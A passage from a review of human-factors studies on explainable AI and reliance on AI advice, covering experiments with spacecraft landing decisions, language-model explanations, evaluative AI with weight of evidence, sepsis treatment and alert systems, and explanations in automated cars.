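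Two other studies in the review had more favorable results for explanations, but they measured different outcomes. Among 118 people without medical expertise, counterfactual explanations did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that highlight parts of an image. In a survey, 97 clinicians found a common kind of saliency map easy to understand and trustworthy. These results are compatible with the neurosurgeons' scores, because people can like and even understand an explanation without making better diagnoses.

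### Showing people what the system saw

A system can show the operator the information behind its recommendation instead of giving reasons. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, tried this with 90 people who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They used six charts of the proposed flight path to decide whether to land a probe. Some first saw the landing conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the site and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere.

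Before learning the AI system's decision, people who had seen the conditions generally made the same decision as the system 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those who had not. The researchers used this agreement as a rough measure of shared situation awareness. They acknowledge that because the system was always right, agreeing with it was the same as deciding correctly.

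Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, separated the two by using a system that was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather. They compared 180 people in four groups. The first saw only the charts. The second also saw the landing conditions, which the researchers called context. The third received a one-sentence explanation that cited two or three of the charts, and the fourth had both context and explanation. When the system was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its decision, so a careful reader might catch the mistake.

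People with only the charts made about 70 per cent of decisions correctly. The groups that also had context, an explanation or both averaged about 80 per cent, with no reliable difference between them. Even with this help, people followed the system in roughly 40 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

The groups differed reliably in accuracy, but not in how often they agreed with the system overall. Srivastava and Feigh treat 60 per cent as the ideal level of agreement, because the system was right 60 per cent of the time. But the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether people agreed when the system was right. Someone who agreed in a random 60 per cent of cases would decide correctly only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

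Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that context reduces over-reliance, because people who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the system slightly more often. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report a p-value far below 0.0001, but their test statistic (F = 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it doesn't show that context and explanation differ from each other. The data for the two groups without explanations came from earlier experiments, so people were not randomly assigned across all four groups.

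People did well without hearing any of the system's reasons, which is the interesting result for Baber's theory. Training had already taught them how to read the charts, so they may have shared enough of the system's definition of relevance to need only the features. Context also gave them the weather, which they needed to work out when the system failed. In a control room where the operator and the system already share a definition of relevance, showing the operator the readings may be enough. The readings would be less useful to the controller who sees the same inflow figure the system uses but takes it as good news.

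### What people think a language model knows

An explanation also affects how reliable people think the system is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's explanations of its answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to judge largely by the explanation.

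The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The calibration gap is their term for the difference in how well the model's confidence and people's estimates match the model's actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its answer a probability of 46 per cent, and a person who has read its explanation estimates it at 95 per cent.

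People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the model begin with wording that matched its confidence, expressing uncertainty when its confidence was low.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models' accuracy was only 50 to 63 per cent. Someone who knew roughly how well a model usually performs would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations were more convincing, or why people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

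The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now superseded, and current models may express doubt differently. The effect of length is less likely to have changed, because it depends on readers, and it is unrelated to features or relevance. An operator may become more willing to accept a recommendation because its explanation is four paragraphs long, without learning anything more about the situation or the system.

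### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

All these systems gave a recommendation along with information meant to help people judge it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes leaving out the recommendation. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the person suggests a hypothesis and the system provides evidence for and against it.

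In the ring-road example, the controller might ask about her idea that the surge at ramp 9 will pass in five minutes. The system could reply that surges after earlier matches were usually short, which supports her idea, and that the queue is still growing, which does not. She could then ask for the evidence that a jam is coming. This exchange resembles questioning and comparing frames in Klein's theory, and it lets her bring up the match without first rejecting a recommendation.

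Miller hoped this would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, in which people reject good advice. An older remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI system's answer. But studies of radiologists found that those who decided first were less likely to use the system's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation makes decisions at scale. He also expects evaluative AI to reuse existing methods, including feature importance scores.

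Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

A feature with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a house belongs in the most expensive third of the market. If 60 per cent of expensive houses are new, compared with 15 per cent of the others, newness has a weight of log(0.60 ÷ 0.15), or +1.39 using natural logarithms. If 30 per cent of expensive houses lack air conditioning, compared with 40 per cent of the others, its absence has a weight of log(0.30 ÷ 0.40), or −0.29. If the two features are independent, the weights add up to +1.10, which raises the probability that a new house without air conditioning is expensive from one third to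 60 per cent.

Le and colleagues also suggest multiplying each weight by how important the person considers the feature, so that the calculation includes the user's own definition of relevance. In their example, a clinician examines a photograph of a patient's skin. Dense hair may carry a high weight because of a pattern in the data, but the clinician knows that it is irrelevant and can set its importance to zero. The clinicians in the Michigan trial needed to discount bone density in much the same way, but they would first have had to recognise that it was influencing the model. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that applies weight of evidence to images of possible skin cancer and shows what supports or contradicts each diagnosis.

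To test the idea, Le and colleagues ran two experiments in which members of the public used six features of a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction.

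Participants divided 100 points among the three prices, and the researchers scored them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. Giving 80 per cent to a price scored 0.04 if that price was correct and 0.64 if it was wrong. Unlike a count of correct answers, this method penalises confident wrong answers more than unsure ones.

The hypothesis-driven group made better decisions than either of the other groups. They over-relied less than people who saw a recommendation, but under-relied slightly more. They also under-relied less than people who saw the evidence for a hidden prediction. These results favour Miller's proposal on correct decisions, the outcome that matters most.

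It is less clear that the benefit came about for the reason Miller proposed. Participants did not have to form a hypothesis before they saw the evidence, and they received evidence on three possible answers, while the other groups received evidence on only one. The extra information could account for some of the benefit. Participants could also work out the hidden prediction by comparing the total weight for each price. The researchers had balanced the data so that each price was equally common, and they say the system would then predict the price with the highest total.

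The measure of reliance is also hard to interpret, because two of the three groups never saw a prediction. For those groups, over-reliance can only have meant giving the same wrong answer as the system. They might have done so because the evidence misled them or because they made the same mistake on their own.

Another concern is that the hypothesis-driven group's written reasons focused more on the evidence supplied and less on what they already knew than the other groups' did, although Miller's aim was to support people's own thinking. This probably did little harm when participants were pricing houses from six features, but it could matter more for the controller, whose main advantage over the system is that she knows about the football match.

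## Interviews and observation: clinicians, crime analysts and drivers

To find out what operators know that a system doesn't, researchers have to interview them or watch them work. The ring-road controller's football match is an invented example, and an experiment that gives everyone the same six facts about a house excludes this kind of knowledge. Interviews and observation also show what people do with advice besides accepting or rejecting it.

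### People explaining things to each other

Outside the laboratory, explanations usually begin with somebody wanting to know something, whereas in most experiments the researcher puts them on the screen. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, studied 73 existing cases of explaining and developed two models from them, one of local explaining, in which a device has done something surprising and the learner wants to know why, and one of global explaining, in which the learner wants to know how the device works.

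*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports, from research on a large collection of cases, that global and local explanations often overlap in practice. People illustrate how a system works with examples of what it did, and when they explain a single action they also say something about how the system generally behaves. A controller whose screen shows the wrong ramp might need to hear both that the graph is for ramp 6 and that this happens whenever a calculation runs late. A LIME chart or a saliency map gives her only a local explanation.

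People also want explanations when nothing surprising has happened. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that have come up in work on XAI systems, such as what the system will do next, what it can't do and what to do if it gets something wrong. An operator can ask any of these while agreeing with the system about the situation, so disagreement is only one reason to want an explanation.

Klein and colleagues say that explaining includes taking account of what the learner knows and finding out whether they are satisfied. A person can do this by asking a question or watching the learner's face. A display that prints the same reasons for every operator does neither, so it can't identify what an operator has misunderstood or when to stop explaining.

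However, learners may be satisfied too early. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) points to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

Mueller and colleagues describe research by Lamia Alam (2020), who found that physicians used different explanations at different points in a diagnosis. In her simulated AI diagnosis system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when errors were occurring or the diagnosis was changing. Physicians often gave a rationale in words, but written rationales did not make users of the simulated system more satisfied. This may be because a physician chooses when to give a rationale and can answer questions about it.

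Collections of cases are useful for discovering the forms that explanations take. They are less reliable for judging how often each form occurs or how well it works, because people tend to record memorable cases. They are unlikely to include, for example, a listener who nodded but misunderstood the explanation and never found out.

Intelligence analysts often have time to question an explainer. In *How analysts think* (2019), a source for CREST's report on explanation, Hepenstal, Wong and colleagues interviewed criminal intelligence analysts. This preliminary study examined what analysts need from a conversational AI system. It can help a designer decide what such a system should do, but it cannot show whether analysts would reach better conclusions by using one.

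Conversation could also let analysts correct the system, which they could not do if it only answered questions. For example, an analyst might know that a warehouse changed owners last month and that a particular informant tends to exaggerate. In Baber's terms, the change of ownership is a feature the system lacks, while the informant's habit is a reason to treat a feature it already has as less relevant.

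### Clinicians thinking aloud

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Clinicians give intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both to keep up the patient's blood pressure. Guidelines recommend fluids first but leave room for judgement, and often no one can know which treatment would have been best for a particular patient.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the others were less senior but also made treatment decisions independently. The treatment advice they saw came from the AI Clinician, an existing type of model that the researchers retrained on the records of 18,143 patients. It assigns a patient's condition to one of 750 states,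 then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours.

Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with a one-sentence recommendation. For the third, a chart also showed the five measurements that contributed most to placing the patient in that state. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had used each for similar patients.

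Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by what they said:

| Response to the AI | Clinicians | Decisions with AI advice | No sign of influence | Whole decision changed to follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Considered it | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trusted it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians who "considered" the advice either followed it completely or dismissed it. Those who negotiated often followed only part of it, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluids. "Accept" and "reject" buttons would have hidden this pattern, which was the most common.

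The rate of agreement would also have been a misleading measure of the AI's influence. The clinicians' choices matched the AI's in roughly 30 of the 72 decisions (about 42 per cent), but they changed their whole decision to follow its recommendation in only 12. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation still matched it a third of the time.

The charts made the AI seem more useful to clinicians but didn't change how often they agreed with it. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the recommendation alone. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some of the increase may have come from clinicians getting used to the system. The order may also partly explain why they found the case with the chart of treatments harder than the one without AI.

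### What the clinicians disagreed about

Sivaraman and colleagues named the four responses but did not classify disagreements as being about features, relevance or beliefs. Those terms are Baber's, and they fit some of the clinicians' comments well.

One clinician assumed a recommendation was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart instead showed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste in the blood, and the clinician spent extra effort trying to guess where the recommendation came from. The explanation revealed that the clinician and the AI were using different features, but it did not resolve the difference.

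Another clinician saw the blood urea nitrogen on the chart but could not work out why a low value should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. The chart could not have settled this disagreement about relevance, because it explained only why the model had placed the patient in a particular state, not why the model favoured a treatment for that state. In Baber's scheme, the chart explained a cluster but gave no belief or policy.

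Beliefs also differed. For one patient, the AI recommended a vasopressor and a small amount of fluid. A clinician disagreed because high blood sugar might have been making the patient lose a lot of fluid in her urine. The clinician was reasoning about what caused the patient's condition, whereas the AI had only estimated which treatments were associated with survival among patients in the same state.

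Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, and one said they never went straight to vasopressors. In Baber's terms, this was a disagreement about policy. The clinicians may not always have been right, since Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that giving vasopressors early can help.

Some disagreements came from how the designers had set up the model. It sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, a dose that one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The designers had divided past doses into groups containing roughly equal numbers of doses. Patients presumably received little fluid in most four-hour periods, so the groups covered mostly small amounts. A clinician would have found no medical reason for the 75 millilitres. A global explanation of how the model chose its doses would have helped more here than any list of the patient's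 measurements.

Baber's four moves do not fit disagreements about timing well. One clinician did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they didn't work. The clinician disputed only when to act, not the features or their relevance.

Some clinicians accepted advice without agreeing on the reasons for it. One said that once they and the AI agreed on the general approach, they were willing to let it decide the exact amount of fluid, which fits Baber's idea that a partial overlap can be enough. Another gave up a plan to use vasopressors after seeing that few others had used them for similar patients. This is closer to following the crowd, and three other clinicians worried that the chart would lead novices to copy common mistakes.

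Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside. For example, they could raise the patient's legs to test whether fluids were likely to help, or use ultrasound. One would do both to settle a disagreement with the AI about how much fluid to give. These tests would supply information that the AI lacked, but the clinicians in the study didn't have it either because they saw only the records. The study therefore shows that clinicians consider such information decisive, but not how they would use it or whether it would improve their decisions.

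Thinking aloud reveals reasons that a record of choices would miss, but people do not say everything they think. In three of the 21 decisions by clinicians who ignored the AI, the clinician never mentioned its recommendation but could still have been influenced by it. Sivaraman and colleagues also chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, so disagreement may be less common in everyday use.

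Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four responses to appropriate reliance, since the clinicians who negotiated saw a range of reasonable treatments and could overrule the AI for specific reasons. But nobody knows which parts of the advice were right, so the study can't show whether they kept the good parts. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that following only parts of the advice may have made decisions less consistent.

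### A sepsis alert in daily use

Clinicians who have used a system on their own patients can say what they came to rely on. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses at a hospital in the north-eastern United States. All had spent at least six months using TREWS, a system that alerts clinicians to patients at risk of sepsis. A clinician can respond to an alert by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert, or pausing it until more information is available. TREWS also lists the measurements in its model and stars the most important ones.

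The clinicians used TREWS without fully understanding how it worked. Some thought it checked whether readings had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had, but it had learned patterns across many measurements. The clinicians did not think that understanding the system's reasoning in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to study which features mattered most.

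They had come to trust the system in other ways, by seeing how it behaved with different kinds of patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and reading about how its developers had tested it. They also valued being able to ask questions about its design. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients used to develop and test it resembled the physician's own.

This may be weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that operators need to agree with a system about features, relevance and beliefs. Responding to an alert requires much less agreement than accepting a recommended treatment, because a clinician can respond by going to see the patient. Several interviewees stressed the visible signs and other information available at the bedside, and one said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Clinicians in the trial of biased diagnostic models could not see a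 patient in person.

After feedback from clinicians, the developers also set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians could verify that something was wrong. Henry and colleagues do not use Baber's terms, but the delay made it more likely that the clinician and the system would attend to the same feature. It also meant giving up some early warnings. Clinicians said that to act before symptoms appeared, they would want evidence from a clinical trial, or experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

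The clinicians' mistaken idea of how TREWS worked was an error in their mental model of the machine, not in their situation model of the patient, but it could still have affected their decisions. A clinician who thought the alert checked each reading against a limit might dismiss it when every reading looked normal, even though the combination was worrying. The interviews do not show whether this happened.

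Before another hospital system introduced a sepsis alert, clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to know how the model had been developed and which factors went into its predictions. The two groups may not disagree, because wanting to know in advance what a system takes into account is different from wanting to know why it raised an alert for a particular patient. People may also lose interest in a system's reasons once they have seen it work, but researchers would have to interview the same people before and after its introduction to find out.

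Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians who had used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to take part, so the sample was not random and excluded anyone who had given up on the system sooner. The interviewers were familiar with TREWS, and the clinicians compared it with an alert that had frustrated them.

Records from this and four other hospitals show that clinicians commonly used the system, entering an evaluation for 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts. They kept responding even though only 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated concerned confirmed cases of sepsis. The records support the clinicians' account of how they used TREWS, but do not show why they came to trust it.

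The interviews also can't show that the starred measurements had no effect. Nobody used TREWS without the stars, and people often misjudge what influences them. In Bauer and colleagues' investment experiment, charts changed people's judgements. To measure the effect of the stars, researchers would have to show them to some clinicians and not others, then compare the two groups' decisions.

### Drivers and automated cars

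A driver supervising an automated car usually learns of a decision after the car has begun to act on it, and may have only a moment to decide whether to take over. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) propose that the car's explanations should depend on what the driver has noticed, how she has interpreted it and what she expects.

They call these three levels the spatial, semantic and cognitive registers. These roughly correspond to features, relevance and beliefs in Baber's account, although the cognitive register also includes the driver's mental model of the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. An explanation is unnecessary and may distract the driver if she has already seen the pedestrian, but it could be vital if she hasn't, because it supplies a feature she lacks.

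At other times, the driver sees something but does not know what to make of it, such as a mattress on a motorway or a horse crossing a junction. She may then need to know how it will affect what the car does next. Some newer systems classify an object as dangerous or not from its position relative to the car's path, without identifying it. They can brake for the mattress but can't report what it is. In Baber's terms, the object is relevant to both the car and the driver, but only the driver knows what it is.

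Some of the evidence for this framework comes from research in instrumented vehicles, where the researchers collected video and field notes and interviewed drivers afterwards. They are analysing what 37 experienced drivers, including driving instructors, said about their driving. So far they have found that expert drivers explain things differently in different driving contexts, and they are turning these patterns into templates for a car's explanations.

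This shows what explanations drivers give, not when they want to receive them, though Rakotonirainy and colleagues present it as evidence about the demand for explanations. Their study of how passengers seek and use explanations during an automated drive is still to come. Experienced drivers may also be a poor guide to what passengers need. They do much of their driving without thinking about it and may leave those parts out of their explanations, while instructors are used to explaining things to learners.

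Some earlier research does address when to give explanations. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite a 2023 on-road study to support the view that people prefer explanations only in critical driving conditions. This fits Alam's finding that explanations of a diagnosis mattered mainly when something was going wrong or changing. But a driver who has missed a hazard doesn't know she needs an explanation, so explanations can't depend on her asking for them.

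Rakotonirainy and colleagues suggest estimating what a driver has perceived from predictions of where she is looking. In Morar's ramp-metering experiment, however, students typically looked at all or nearly all of the panels and still failed to act on mismatched ramp numbers. A driver could likewise look towards a pedestrian without registering that he is about to step into the road. If the car relied only on her gaze direction, it would withhold an explanation she needed.
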